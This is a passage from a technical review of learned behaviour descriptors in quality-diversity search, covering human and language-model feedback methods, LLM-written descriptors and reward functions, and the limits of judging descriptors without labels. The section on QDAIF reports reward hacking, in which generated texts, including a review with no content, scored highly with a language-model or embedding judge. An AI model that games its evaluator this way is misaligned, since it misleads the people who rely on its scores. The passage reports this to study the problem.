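With only four runs per method, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. On new obstacles, the evolved descriptors that started from trajectories were barely better than CVT-MAP-Elites. More runs would have required a lot of computing time, since each took about 300 hours on 40 processors.

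The evolved archives also shrank to about 100 controllers, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 for the other two methods. The score was an average over the archive, which rises when weak controllers are removed. A descriptor can remove them by putting most behaviours in the same few cells, because each cell keeps only its fastest controller. A small archive helped a damaged robot find a good gait in only a few trials, but if the robot had time for more trials, a larger archive sometimes contained a better gait. When Bossens and Tarapore included a bonus for archive size in a separate mathematical test problem, the archives kept about 10,000 solutions.

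Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to build directly on this work. Recent papers have mostly used other approaches, such as the occupancy measures of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to write the descriptor.

### The objective is still needed

Meyerson's method learns only from successful runs, so it needs a test of success and a generic descriptor that sometimes produces runs that pass it. The other methods can learn from partial success, but they still need a fitness function or some other way to identify useful controllers. All of these methods therefore rely, at least while learning the descriptor, on the objective it was supposed to replace.

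This is a minor problem in a maze, where reaching the goal is hard but checking whether the robot has reached it is easy. It is more serious when the objective is hard to write down. If the test of success is a high average ground velocity, Sims's falling creatures pass it, and the weights will emphasise whatever distinguishes those creatures from the initial population.

Learning a descriptor from solved tasks requires that some runs already succeed. Meyerson and colleagues argue that the training tasks can be easier than the tasks that matter, so the generic descriptor doesn't have to solve the hard ones. Their forest results support this to some extent, since training in simple closed mazes gave the best results in complex open ones.

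However, much of that gain probably came from ignoring the trees, which requires only training mazes where the robot never senses them. The gain doesn't show that easy mazes provide the right information for solving hard ones. For the mazes without trees, all the training data came from complex mazes, and I2S gave the largest weights mostly to actions that avoid the direct approach to the goal. If every training maze had a direct route, successful robots would seldom need those actions, and I2S might give them little weight. The experiments did not test this. "Simple" mazes also had no maximum route length, so the easier training sets may have included some long routes.

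The training tasks therefore have to be easy enough to solve but still contain the kind of difficulty that makes the later tasks hard. Even easy tasks need a test of success, and a designer who can't write a test for whether a robot has cleaned a large office properly will have the same trouble with a small one.

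## Can people or language models supply the descriptor?

A designer who can't write a test for a well-cleaned office may still be able to watch three robots at work and tell which two clean similarly. These judgements can train a descriptor without a reward, a test of success or a list of the features that matter. Language models can make such judgements more cheaply than people, and can also write a descriptor directly as code.

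### Which two are alike?

The usual question concerns three behaviours, A, B and C: is A more like B or more like C? A network turns each behaviour into a point in behaviour space, and training adjusts the network until the distances between points agree with the answers. If the judge chose B, the loss for that triplet is

loss = max(0, *m* + *D*(A, B) − *D*(A, C))

where *D* is the distance between two points and *m*, the margin, is a small positive number. Suppose A and B are slow walks and C is a hop. The judge says that A is more like B, but the network currently puts A at a distance of 0.9 from B and 0.6 from C. With a margin of 0.05, the loss is 0.05 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.35. Training reduces it by moving A closer to B and further from C. Once B is closer than C by at least 0.05, the loss is zero and this triplet stops affecting the network.

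The judge doesn't have to give a number or a reason, but the answers don't determine what each coordinate means. Rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged, so the first coordinate may well be a mixture of speed and height.

Some sets of answers don't fit any distance. Suppose a person says that A is more like B than like C, that B is more like C than like A, and that C is more like A than like B. Then the distance AB must be shorter than AC, BC shorter than AB, and AC shorter than BC, which is impossible. Someone could easily give these answers by thinking about speed in one comparison and posture in the next.

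### Tests with simulated judges

Two research groups published methods of this kind within eight days of each other in October 2023. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes QDHF, which alternates between searching with MAP-Elites and collecting judgements. It first collects judgements of random solutions. After 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, it collects judgements of solutions from the current archive, retrains the descriptor and sorts the archive again. It needs these later judgements because the first solutions are mostly poor, and the differences between them may not be the ones that matter between good solutions.

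The researchers tested QDHF on a simulated arm with ten joints and on a maze robot. A program made the judgements in place of a person, by comparing the true final positions of the arm's tip or the robot. It made 1,000 judgements for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table compares QDHF with MAP-Elites, using the true position as its descriptor; QDHF-Base, which collects all its judgements at the start, on random solutions; and AURORA, which learns from sensor data without any judgements. The numbers are QD scores, calculated by sorting the solutions by true position. The AURORA row gives the best of four versions in each column.

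| Descriptor | Arm, everything found | Arm, final archive | Maze, everything found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

The columns for everything found include solutions that the search discarded. By this measure, QDHF does nearly as well as using the true position. But a user normally receives the final archive. In the maze, QDHF's archive scored about half as much as the one based on true position and no more than the archives of the other two methods, though it covered slightly more of the maze than those two did.

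These tests also made the descriptor fairly easy to find. QDHF learns a weighted sum of features that someone has already chosen, and in both tests the descriptor could be written as such a sum. For the arm, the features were the sines and cosines of the direction of each link, and a suitable weighted sum of these is exactly the position of the tip. For the maze, the features were the robot's position at every step, so they already included its final position. But AURORA had the same features, so the arm results do show that the judgements helped QDHF find the right sum.

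To imitate human error, Ding and colleagues reversed some of the arm answers at random. Reversing 5% had no significant effect. With 20% reversed, QDHF did worse but still beat QDHF-Base, even when QDHF-Base was given perfect answers.

In a third experiment, QDHF searched for varied pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The 10,000 judgements came from DreamSim, a model of image similarity trained on about 20,000 triplets labelled by people. For a prompt about a bear in a national park, one coordinate of the learned descriptor roughly followed the size of the bear and the other followed the landscape. People then compared QDHF's pictures with the best-matching pictures from random generation in a blind test. They judged QDHF's set more varied in 67% of the ratings and the other set more varied in 25%. They preferred QDHF's set in 58% and the other set in 32%. This is stronger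 evidence than the simulated tests provided that a learned descriptor can capture differences people notice, though people contributed to the training only through DreamSim.

### A different loss

In the other method, DivHF, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, ask which two of three behaviours are most alike and which two differ most. The two pairs always have one behaviour in common, so we can call the similar pair A and B and the different pair A and C. The network's probability for the judge's answer is

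*P* = exp(λ*s*(A, B)) / [exp(λ*s*(A, B)) + exp(λ*s*(A, C))]

where *s* is similarity and λ sets how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. The loss is −log *P*.

If similarity is minus the distance and λ is 1, then in the earlier example, where B is 0.9 away and C is 0.6 away, *P* is 0.43 and DivHF's loss is 0.85. If training swaps these distances, QDHF's loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. DivHF's loss is still 0.55, so training keeps pulling B closer and pushing C away, though less strongly than before.

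Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots, again with a program as the judge. The program answered questions about 25,000 triplets by comparing the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The network had to learn from the robots' trajectories what the judge was comparing. The researchers then measured how often the network identified both the most similar and the most different pair in new triplets. Random guessing would get both right about 17% of the time.

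| Robot | Both pairs correct: autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF | QD score (thousands): QDHF's loss | DivHF | True foot contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 784 | 853 | 2,550 |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 372 | 354 | 700 |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 266 | 279 | 797 |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 212 | 350 | 725 |

DivHF identified the pairs far better than the autoencoder, which was trained without judgements, on every robot except the Humanoid, where the difference was small. But MAP-Elites did about 2.5 times as well on average with true foot contact as with DivHF's descriptor. A descriptor that agreed with the judge more often was also not always better for the search. On HalfCheetah, the two least accurate of the five versions trained on judgements had the highest QD scores.

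The comparison with QDHF covers only the loss function, not the repeated questions, which seem to have been the main reason QDHF succeeded with the arm.

The similarity measure may be one reason for the gap between DivHF and true foot contact. Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It treats (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) as identical, but MAP-Elites would put them in different cells. The judgements therefore did not constrain each behaviour's distance from the origin, although the archive depended on it.

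The number of questions is another problem. At ten seconds each, 25,000 questions would take a person about 69 hours, and Wang and colleagues list as a limitation their finding that too few questions could lead to poor results. Their judge and the one for QDHF's arm and maze each applied a particular descriptor to every triplet. The experiments therefore show that similarity judgements can communicate a descriptor the judge already has, but not that a person comparing robots has a consistent one.

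### Asking for more or less

People can often name the difference they care about. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. Few users could write a formula for a soft gait, but anyone can watch the robot and ask it to walk more softly.

The robot's developers first rank recorded clips by each named attribute, for example by judging one clip softer than another. In one of the two versions of the method, a network then learns to give every clip a score for each attribute. If two clips have softness scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that a person would call the first one softer with a probability of 73%. These scores form a descriptor with named coordinates. A second network then learns a reward that takes target scores as an input, such as −1.5 for softness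 and 2.0 for step size. A policy trained on this reward should produce behaviour with roughly those scores.

In the second stage, a user watches a clip and asks for more or less of an attribute. The system changes the target and updates the policy, and these steps repeat until the behaviour is right. The user can therefore specify a target descriptor without knowing its numerical value.

Across four tasks and nine attributes, Guan and colleagues needed about 200 labelled clips to learn the attributes. Users could then get the behaviour they wanted with about ten rounds of feedback, whereas learning a reward from a user's preferences took hundreds of answers for each task. Users need to give less feedback partly because the developers have already done work that later users can share. This also depends on the developers having chosen the right attributes. Someone who wants a robot to walk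 more cheerfully will need new labelled clips if the developers didn't include cheerfulness.

### Alike or better?

In preference-based reward learning, a person sees two clips and says which is better. A network learns a reward for each step, and the model assumes that

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sums of the learned rewards over the two clips. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, is based on this idea. The formula has the same form as DivHF's, but the judge answers a different question.

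Similarity judgements contain no information about which direction in a learned behaviour space is better, because reversing the sign of every coordinate leaves all the distances, and so all the predicted answers, the same. Reversing the sign of every learned reward, by contrast, reverses every predicted preference. Guan and colleagues' attributes do have a direction, since one gait is softer than another, but a softer gait isn't always a better one.

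Suppose three robots each carry a cup of coffee past a table. The first passes on the left and the second on the right, and both deliver the coffee. The third passes on the left and spills it. A person who does not care about the route would rate the first two equally and the third lower. A reward learned from these ratings would discourage spilling but give no reason to keep both routes.

Similarity judgements depend on what the judge notices. A judge who looks at the route will group the first and third robots, and a judge who looks at the outcome will group the first and second. Only the second judge's answers favour a descriptor that records spills.

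The two kinds of learning share several sources of error. A judge can only respond to what the recording shows, so dirt hidden under a rug looks the same as dirt removed. Random mistakes tend to average out, as Ding and colleagues' test suggests, but the error remains if every judge overlooks the same difference. If people also disagree, with some judging by route and others by outcome, a single network will learn a compromise that may suit neither group. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

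A network can also be wrong about behaviour unlike any that people have judged. This is particularly serious for a learned reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the network rates highly, even by mistake. A learned descriptor that only sorts an archive creates less of this pressure. But novelty search rewards distance, so it would favour any behaviour that the network wrongly places far from everything else. QDHF reduces the problem by repeatedly having people judge behaviours that the search has recently found.

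### Language models as judges of writing

A language model can answer thousands of questions, and a person can tell it in ordinary language what to compare. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* by Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) presents QDAIF, a method that applies this to creative writing by running MAP-Elites on texts instead of robot controllers. A language model writes each new text after receiving examples from the archive. For short stories about a spy and a politician, QDAIF then uses one prompt to check whether the result is a good story on this topic and another to check whether it is romance or horror. The probabilities of the possible answers give the quality score and the descriptor, respectively.

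Equal steps in these probabilities don't correspond to equal changes in how a story reads, so Bradley and colleagues made the bins narrower near the two ends of the scale, which fitted people's impressions better. People still had to decide how finely to divide the model's measurements.

QDAIF had significantly higher QD scores than four simpler methods on opinion pieces and stories, by the model's own ratings. The researchers also asked six people, co-authors and colleagues, to rate a sample of texts without knowing which method had produced them. The model's choice of category for a text matched a person's 73% of the time, the same rate at which two people's choices matched. When both people chose the same category and it wasn't "neutral", the model's choice matched theirs 95% of the time.

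QDAIF's advantage was much smaller when people rated the texts. Its QD score was 0.772, compared with 0.767 for repeatedly using one fixed prompt with three handwritten examples. People rated the quality of the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on average, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9 for QDAIF's.

In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote and rated poems, with five genres and five tones as the descriptor. QDAIF got a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for generating poems without asking for variety and 99 for rewriting the same poem each time. It still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. Bradley and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for a particular genre and tone in each rewrite. This did about as well as asking GPT-4 for new poems with randomly chosen genres and tones. If the categories have names and the model can write what the prompt asks for, a search may not add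 much variety.

### A review with nothing in it

*Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, an Aleph Alpha blog post about an earlier version of the work, describes a search for varied reviews of the film *Die Hard*. The descriptor was a language model's estimate of how positive the review was. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, scored each review's quality by its similarity to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, one of the highest-scoring texts was "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

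The sentence satisfied the quality measure by resembling the reference phrase, although it doesn't review anything. The descriptor seems to have been wrong too, because the text was in bin 19 of 20, near the positive end, even though it expresses no opinion of the film.

The blog post reports a QD score of 136 for a version with a second coordinate, which measured whether the review focused on the characters, compared with 42 for a baseline. We can't tell from these scores how many of the texts were real reviews, because the QD score adds up the same quality measure on which the empty review scored highly.

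Bradley and colleagues later compared embedding similarity with direct questions to a language model. In all four pairs of experiments, people rated the texts from the direct-question searches higher in quality. But these searches may have exploited the model's judgement too. Human and model ratings of quality generally rose together, but they were uncorrelated among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking, and suggest using several different models as judges so that a text would have to fool all of them.

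Bradley and colleagues' descriptors could also miss things that any writer would care about. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. They suggest asking a language model to propose the coordinates too.

### Descriptors written as code

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, published in August 2026, does this for a simulated robot arm. A user describes a task in a sentence, such as grasping a mug, and GPT-4o writes the descriptors as Python functions. It receives no examples or advice specific to the task. The prompts explain the purpose of a descriptor, list the quantities that the simulator can measure, and point out that the descriptor doesn't need to measure performance. The researchers divided the work between two prompts:

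- The first asks for four important moments in a run. For the mug, the model chose the first step, the first contact between gripper and mug, the first step when the mug is off the table, and the last step.
- The second asks for four simple quantities to record. For the mug, these were the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and whether the mug was touching the gripper or the floor.

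Combining each moment with each quantity gives 16 descriptors. Some are useless, since the mug is always touching the gripper at the moment of first contact. But the method keeps a separate grid for each descriptor and chooses parents from all of them, so a useless one does little harm.

The language model also writes a test of success and three fitness functions. The method tries each fitness function briefly, then continues with the one that produced the most successes.

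The researchers ran each version five times on four tasks. The table gives the average number of cells that each version filled with successful movements. The cells come from a descriptor that the researchers wrote by hand, and a separate handwritten test determined which movements counted as successful.

| Task | Handwritten descriptor | One descriptor from GPT-4o | 16 descriptors from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
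| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug along a table | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The handwritten descriptor did worst at grasping, even though the score uses that same descriptor. It recorded the gripper's position when it first touched the mug, which can't distinguish between attempts that miss the mug, so the search had little to guide it towards its first successful grasp. The gripper's position at the start of the run is less informative about the grasp, but it can be recorded for every attempt. The researchers expect that in longer runs, the handwritten descriptor would eventually cover more of its own cells than the GPT-4o descriptors would.

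Most of the improvement on the drawer, and much of it on the mug, came from using 16 descriptors at once. The researchers did not test a set of 16 handwritten descriptors, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the language model. With one descriptor each, GPT-4o's version did better than the handwritten one on two tasks, slightly worse on one and equally well on the other. GPT-4o also wrote its version's fitness function and test of success, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptor.

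The results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation for grasping with 16 descriptors was 180.5, almost half the average. The robot's movements were also very simple, since each consisted of a starting pose, closing the gripper and a single straight motion. The researchers did not test any of them on a real robot.

### Why not write the reward?

Language models can also write reward functions. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-Max to write them for simulated robots. In each round, the model writes 16 reward functions as code. The method trains a policy with each one, measures how well the policy does the task, and keeps the five best reward functions found so far as examples for the next round. It uses different prompts to get unusual new rewards, cautious corrections to the best one, and combinations of two good ones. After five rounds, it returns the best of the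 80 reward functions.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks. On six of them, they scored the language model's rewards on a scale where 0 is the result of rewarding only success and 1 is the result of using the reward written by the benchmark's designers. The average score was 2.49, but it depends heavily on one task, opening a cabinet, where the designers' reward rarely worked and the new one scored 8.1. The other five average about 1.4. The new rewards did at least slightly better than the designers' on all six tasks, and the method had the highest average success rate on the eight tasks that required two robot hands.

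These results weaken the case for using descriptors to avoid tuning a reward. If the designer wants one good behaviour and has a reliable measure of success, a language model can do much of the tuning. But Chang and colleagues' method needs that measure to choose between the rewards. For a running robot it was forward speed, much like Karl Sims's measure for his creatures. A better-written reward doesn't help if the robot can score well on this measure by falling over.

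A written descriptor is more useful when the behaviour is chosen after training, as with the damaged six-legged robot. In the robot arm study, someone might later ask the arm to grasp the mug by its handle or turn on the tap at low flow, and the archive may already contain a suitable movement. One could instead ask a language model for a different reward for each way of holding the mug, and train a policy with each. The study didn't compare its archive with this alternative.

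Mistakes in a written descriptor may also do less harm than mistakes in a written reward. A reward that gives too much weight to the gripper's speed affects the whole policy. If a descriptor records that speed unnecessarily, the archive contains fast and slow versions of the same grasp, and the user can ignore the difference. But an error in the test of success would still fill the archive with failures, whichever descriptor the search used.

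A language model might also help with the background knowledge that Lehman says people leave out of their instructions. If a glass stands beside the mug, a model could suggest recording whether the glass falls over. But in the robot arm study, GPT-4o could use only the quantities the researchers had made available. These covered the gripper, the table and the object named in the task, so none of its descriptors could have recorded what happened to the glass.

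## How could anyone tell that a learned descriptor is the right one?

Whether a descriptor comes from sensor data, solved tasks or people's judgements, someone has to check that it captures the differences that matter. The argument that nobody has a reliable way to do this runs as follows:

1. Two behaviours are similar only relative to a choice of which properties count, so data alone can't determine the right descriptor.
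2. The tests that researchers use to compare descriptors disagree about which is better.
3. A search produces behaviour unlike the behaviour used to fit the descriptor, and the descriptor's values may mean little there.
4. Something that matters a great deal, such as a rare accident, may hardly vary in the data, so a method that looks for variation will miss it.

### Every pair equally alike

Suppose an observer records whether each run of a cleaning robot finished the room and whether the vase is intact. There are then four kinds of run. A class is any set of these kinds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 classes, including the empty one. "Finished" is a class, and so is "finished with the vase intact, or unfinished with the vase broken".

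If one run finished with the vase intact and another with it broken, a class that contains both can include or omit each of the other two kinds, so the two runs share 2 × 2 = 4 classes. The same count applies to any two different kinds. The tidy, careful run therefore also shares four classes with a run that left the room dirty and broke the vase, although the two differ in both recorded features. For every pair, four more classes contain only the first run and another four contain only the second. If similarity is the number of shared classes divided by the number that contain at least one of the two runs, every pair has a similarity of 4/12, or one third.

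Satosi Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives the general version, in which *n* kinds form 2^*n* classes and any two kinds share 2^(*n*−2) of them.

One could object that the odd combination above isn't a real property and shouldn't count. Blumson argues that it is hard to find a rule that excludes such combinations and still gives sensible answers. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepts properties joined by "and" but not negations or properties joined by "or". According to Blumson, this implies that each thing has at most one property, so two different things never have any in common. Blumson prefers to count all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. A descriptor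 does this crudely, giving weight to a few properties and none to the rest, but this still requires a way to choose the weights.

In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations can't show which word will fit the next one. Similarly, two descriptors can match on every behaviour recorded so far but differ on the next one.

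The usual reply is that real learning algorithms don't treat all classes equally. An autoencoder gives more weight to differences that take up many pixels, and AutoQD treats policies as similar if they visit nearby states. These built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, are often useful because robots in nearby positions usually have similar prospects. The theorem therefore allows a descriptor to be learned successfully, but it shows that success depends on assumptions that didn't come from the data, such as the choice of sensors, the scale of each reading and the type of network.

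### Coordinates that data can't separate

A related result from research on images concerns disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as an object's size or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

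A simple case shows why. Suppose a walker's speed and stride length vary independently across runs, each with a standard normal distribution after rescaling. Now define two mixtures:

*u* = (speed + stride)/√2 and *v* = (speed − stride)/√2

The mixtures *u* and *v* are also independent, with standard normal distributions. A model that generates the data from them fits exactly as well as one that uses speed and stride, however much data there is. Locatello and colleagues prove that such mixtures exist whenever the underlying factors are independent and continuous, whatever their distributions.

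This mixture only rotates the behaviour space, so it preserves all distances and would not affect novelty search. A user who wanted a faster walker with the same stride would be worse off, because changing either coordinate changes both speed and stride. Other transformations do change distances. For example, one can turn each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. This preserves the overall distribution but moves some neighbouring points apart.

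The proof assumes that the method learns only from the distribution of observations. Recordings of a robot also contain the order of events and the robot's actions. Locatello and colleagues name time and interaction as promising sources of extra information, and they accept that suitable biases may make learning work in practice.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" shows how hard it is to recognise success without labels. It covers more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods, at six settings each, on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels didn't reliably identify the good models.

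Locatello and colleagues also tried using labels on one set of pictures to choose a method and setting for another. The chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement changed too. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

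None of these models described an agent's behaviour, but the same problem arises when an autoencoder learns a descriptor. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the descriptor kept the right information.

### One search, several ways to sort sounds

Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, tested how the choice of descriptor changes what a search finds. They used MAP-Elites to evolve four-second synthesised sounds and scored each sound by its similarity to one recorded musical note. Every descriptor consisted of two numbers, which placed each sound in a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

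The learned descriptors started as 96 numbers describing the shape of a sound's spectrum and how it changes, which PCA or an autoencoder reduced to two. The static versions kept the same descriptor throughout the search, while the dynamic versions refitted it along the way. The manual descriptor recorded the spectrum's slope and its rolloff, the frequency below which most of the sound's energy lies. Each version had five runs of 300,000 evaluations.

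| Descriptor | Share of its own grid filled | Share of the manual grid filled | Diversity | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 89% | 88% | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| PCA, static | 75% | 23% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PCA, dynamic | 44% | 21% | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoder, static | 64% | 16% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder, dynamic | 40% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.44 |

(The paper reports the two coverage columns separately, with slightly different figures for the manual grid.)

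The learned descriptors did badly on coverage of the manual grid, and the manual descriptor did badly on diversity. Jónsson and colleagues emphasise diversity and conclude that automatic descriptors are better for discovering sounds. But diversity here is the average distance between the stored sounds' features, which are apparently the same 96 numbers that PCA and the autoencoder had as input. PCA finds the directions in which those numbers vary most, so it has an advantage on this measure, just as the manual descriptor has on its own grid.

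The diversity measure also overlaps with fitness. If every stored sound is close to the reference note, the sounds can't be very far from each other, so the manual archive's high fitness partly explains its low diversity. When Jónsson and colleagues instead compared each sound with its 15 nearest neighbours in a large collection of recordings, diversity with dynamic PCA rose from 0.51 to 0.80, a bigger change than switching from an autoencoder to PCA produced.

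Jónsson and colleagues used a statistical ranking to choose the features of the manual descriptor, though they call it expert-selected. They chose slope and rolloff because these varied widely and overlapped little with other features across about 290,000 recordings. A musician might have chosen differently. The researchers also noticed more noise in the manual archive's sounds, and found the autoencoder's sounds more coherent than PCA's, though less diverse. These were informal impressions, so it remains unclear which archive a musician would prefer. The researchers say that tests with listeners would strengthen the comparison.

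### Tests with different winners

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five other methods on the simulated robot BipedalWalker, and the results show a similar disagreement between tests. The friction and mass columns show the best policy's total performance over a range of altered conditions.

| Method | QD score in the hand-designed space (× 10,000) | Vendi score | Changed friction | Changed mass |
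|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 6.09 | 12.17 | 1,430 | 296 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.36 | 3.36 | 1,226 | 272 |
| AURORA | 3.00 | 2.88 | 1,309 | 261 |
| Hand-designed descriptor | 1.81 | 1.57 | 30 | 13 |
| SMERL | 0.14 | 5.54 | 496 | 71 |
| DvD-ES | 0.09 | 1.06 | 1,204 | 114 |

AutoQD came first in every column, but the order of the other methods varied between columns. The hand-designed descriptor had about 20 times DvD-ES's QD score but about a fortieth of DvD-ES's friction score. DvD-ES's Vendi score of 1.06 means that its policies all behaved almost identically, so its success with changed friction came from a robust way of walking rather than from variety. SMERL's policies were much more varied but did far worse when friction changed.

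The top-ranked method can depend on the metric. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD ranked first of six methods by QD score, second by Vendi score, and fifth by Vendi score multiplied by the policies' average performance. Each method had only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Bendib and colleagues found another disagreement when they searched inside pretrained behavioural models. The quality and variety of the resulting archives stopped improving early in pretraining, well before the models stopped getting better at new rewards. Someone judging by the archives would therefore stop pretraining sooner than someone judging by performance on new rewards.

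Measuring coverage of a hand-designed descriptor space is easy to run and repeat. It can show that a method recovers a known answer, such as a maze robot's final position, without having that answer built in. But it is circular as evidence that the method can replace hand design, because it assumes that the hand-designed descriptor is right, in which case the learned one is unnecessary. A learned descriptor that improves on a wrong hand-designed one may score lower because it finds differences that the hand-designed one ignores.

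Checking a descriptor against people's judgements avoids this circularity, but people can only judge differences they notice. A descriptor that agrees more closely with those judgements may not improve the search. In the DivHF experiments with a simulated judge, the descriptors that agreed least with the judge had the highest QD scores on HalfCheetah.

Success on new tasks is the test closest to what a user wants. It is also closest to Meyerson's definition of an optimal descriptor as the one that gives the search the best chance of success on a random task from a domain. However, DvD-ES's result shows that a method can do well on this test without a useful descriptor. Performance on the test also depends on which tasks are chosen, since DvD-ES coped much better with changed friction than with changed mass.

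### When the search leaves its data behind

A descriptor fitted early in a search is based mostly on clumsy behaviour. The search then looks for better or different behaviour, so what it finds may be outside the range where the descriptor works.

AutoQD's descriptor could fail to distinguish between new behaviours. Its four numbers measure a policy's embedding along directions that PCA found in the embeddings of stored policies. If a new policy only visits states far from any that the stored policies visited, its similarity to all of them is close to zero, and so is its value along each of those directions. Ignoring approximation error, a robot that had learned to crawl and one that had learned to somersault could then have the same descriptor, and the archive would keep only the fitter one. This case is extreme because a robot's gaits usually share many states. AutoQD also refits the descriptor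 during the search, though not in the last 200 of its 500 iterations.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters to keep updating a learned descriptor during the search. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, continuing to collect judgements during the search clearly improved the results for the arm but not the final archive for the maze. For sounds, refitting PCA made no difference to the final diversity.

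Refitting can move stored behaviours closer together, as with AURORA, and make the archive drop some of them. A dynamic descriptor's coverage is also hard to compare with a static one's, since the percentages refer to different grids. Jónsson and colleagues found that the offspring of a sound in one cell took over a different cell about 35 times per cell on average with dynamic PCA, compared with 7 with static PCA. They interpret this as continued exploration, but attribute part of it to the way stored sounds are re-sorted after each refit.

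Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis write that AURORA has significant difficulty learning from the data that a search produces as it runs. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) instead addresses the changing behaviour space through the archive. Its method needs no fixed grid and worked well in mazes where the descriptor was learned during the search. This shows that a search can work in a changing behaviour space, but not that the descriptor places unfamiliar behaviour correctly.

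None of these experiments measures that directly. A test could freeze the descriptor, collect behaviour from later in the search, and check whether the descriptor still measures similarity as accurately as it did on the earlier behaviour. This would need an independent standard, such as people's judgements or success on new tasks.

### Accidents that hardly ever happen

In an earlier example, one policy in 50 broke a vase, and PCA discarded this difference because the robot's position varied much more. Suppose instead that the robot breaks the vase in only one run in 10,000. A data set of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no broken vase, in which case nothing in the data shows that the vase matters. An autoencoder needs none of the descriptor's numbers to reproduce an unchanging vase, and people who compare clips will never see it break.

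A few examples may not be enough either. Suppose one policy in 1,000 always breaks the vase and the others all behave alike. The largest possible squared distance between two policies in AutoQD is 2, so this policy adds at most about 0.002 to the variance of the embeddings. If the other policies instead vary in several larger ways, PCA with four dimensions will probably drop this small difference. Rescaling the readings wouldn't solve this, because it would also magnify sensor noise and every other rare event.

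Careful engineering can make this worse. If engineers stop dangerous runs early or remove them from the data, accidents vary even less. Giving more weight to policies with higher fitness has the same effect when accidents lower fitness.

A person designing a descriptor by hand can include a quantity that has never varied. For example, an engineer can record a robot's distance from people before it has ever hit anyone. This is an advantage of hand design, but only for hazards that somebody anticipates. A search might also produce accidents by itself, and a refitted descriptor could then detect them. That would be useful in simulation, but on a real robot the accidents would already have happened.

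This part of the argument follows from how the methods work, not from an experiment. Researchers could test it by putting a rare hazard in a simulated room and checking whether the learned descriptor ever separates policies that avoid the hazard from policies that don't.

### What a fair test would measure

There seems to be no standard benchmark for learned descriptors, and much recent work takes the descriptor as given. Bendib and colleagues score their archives by coverage, QD score and best fitness under hand-designed descriptors. Hedayatian and colleagues, who developed RePPO, define diversity relative to a user-supplied descriptor and leave learning descriptors to other work. Research on disentangled images has at least had shared software since Locatello and colleagues released their code and more than 10,000 trained models.

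A fair test of descriptors would give every method the same sensor data, search algorithm and number of evaluations. Otherwise, one can't tell a bad descriptor from a bad search, as AURORA's very different results in different laboratories suggest. The test would also need many random starts, with all the results reported.

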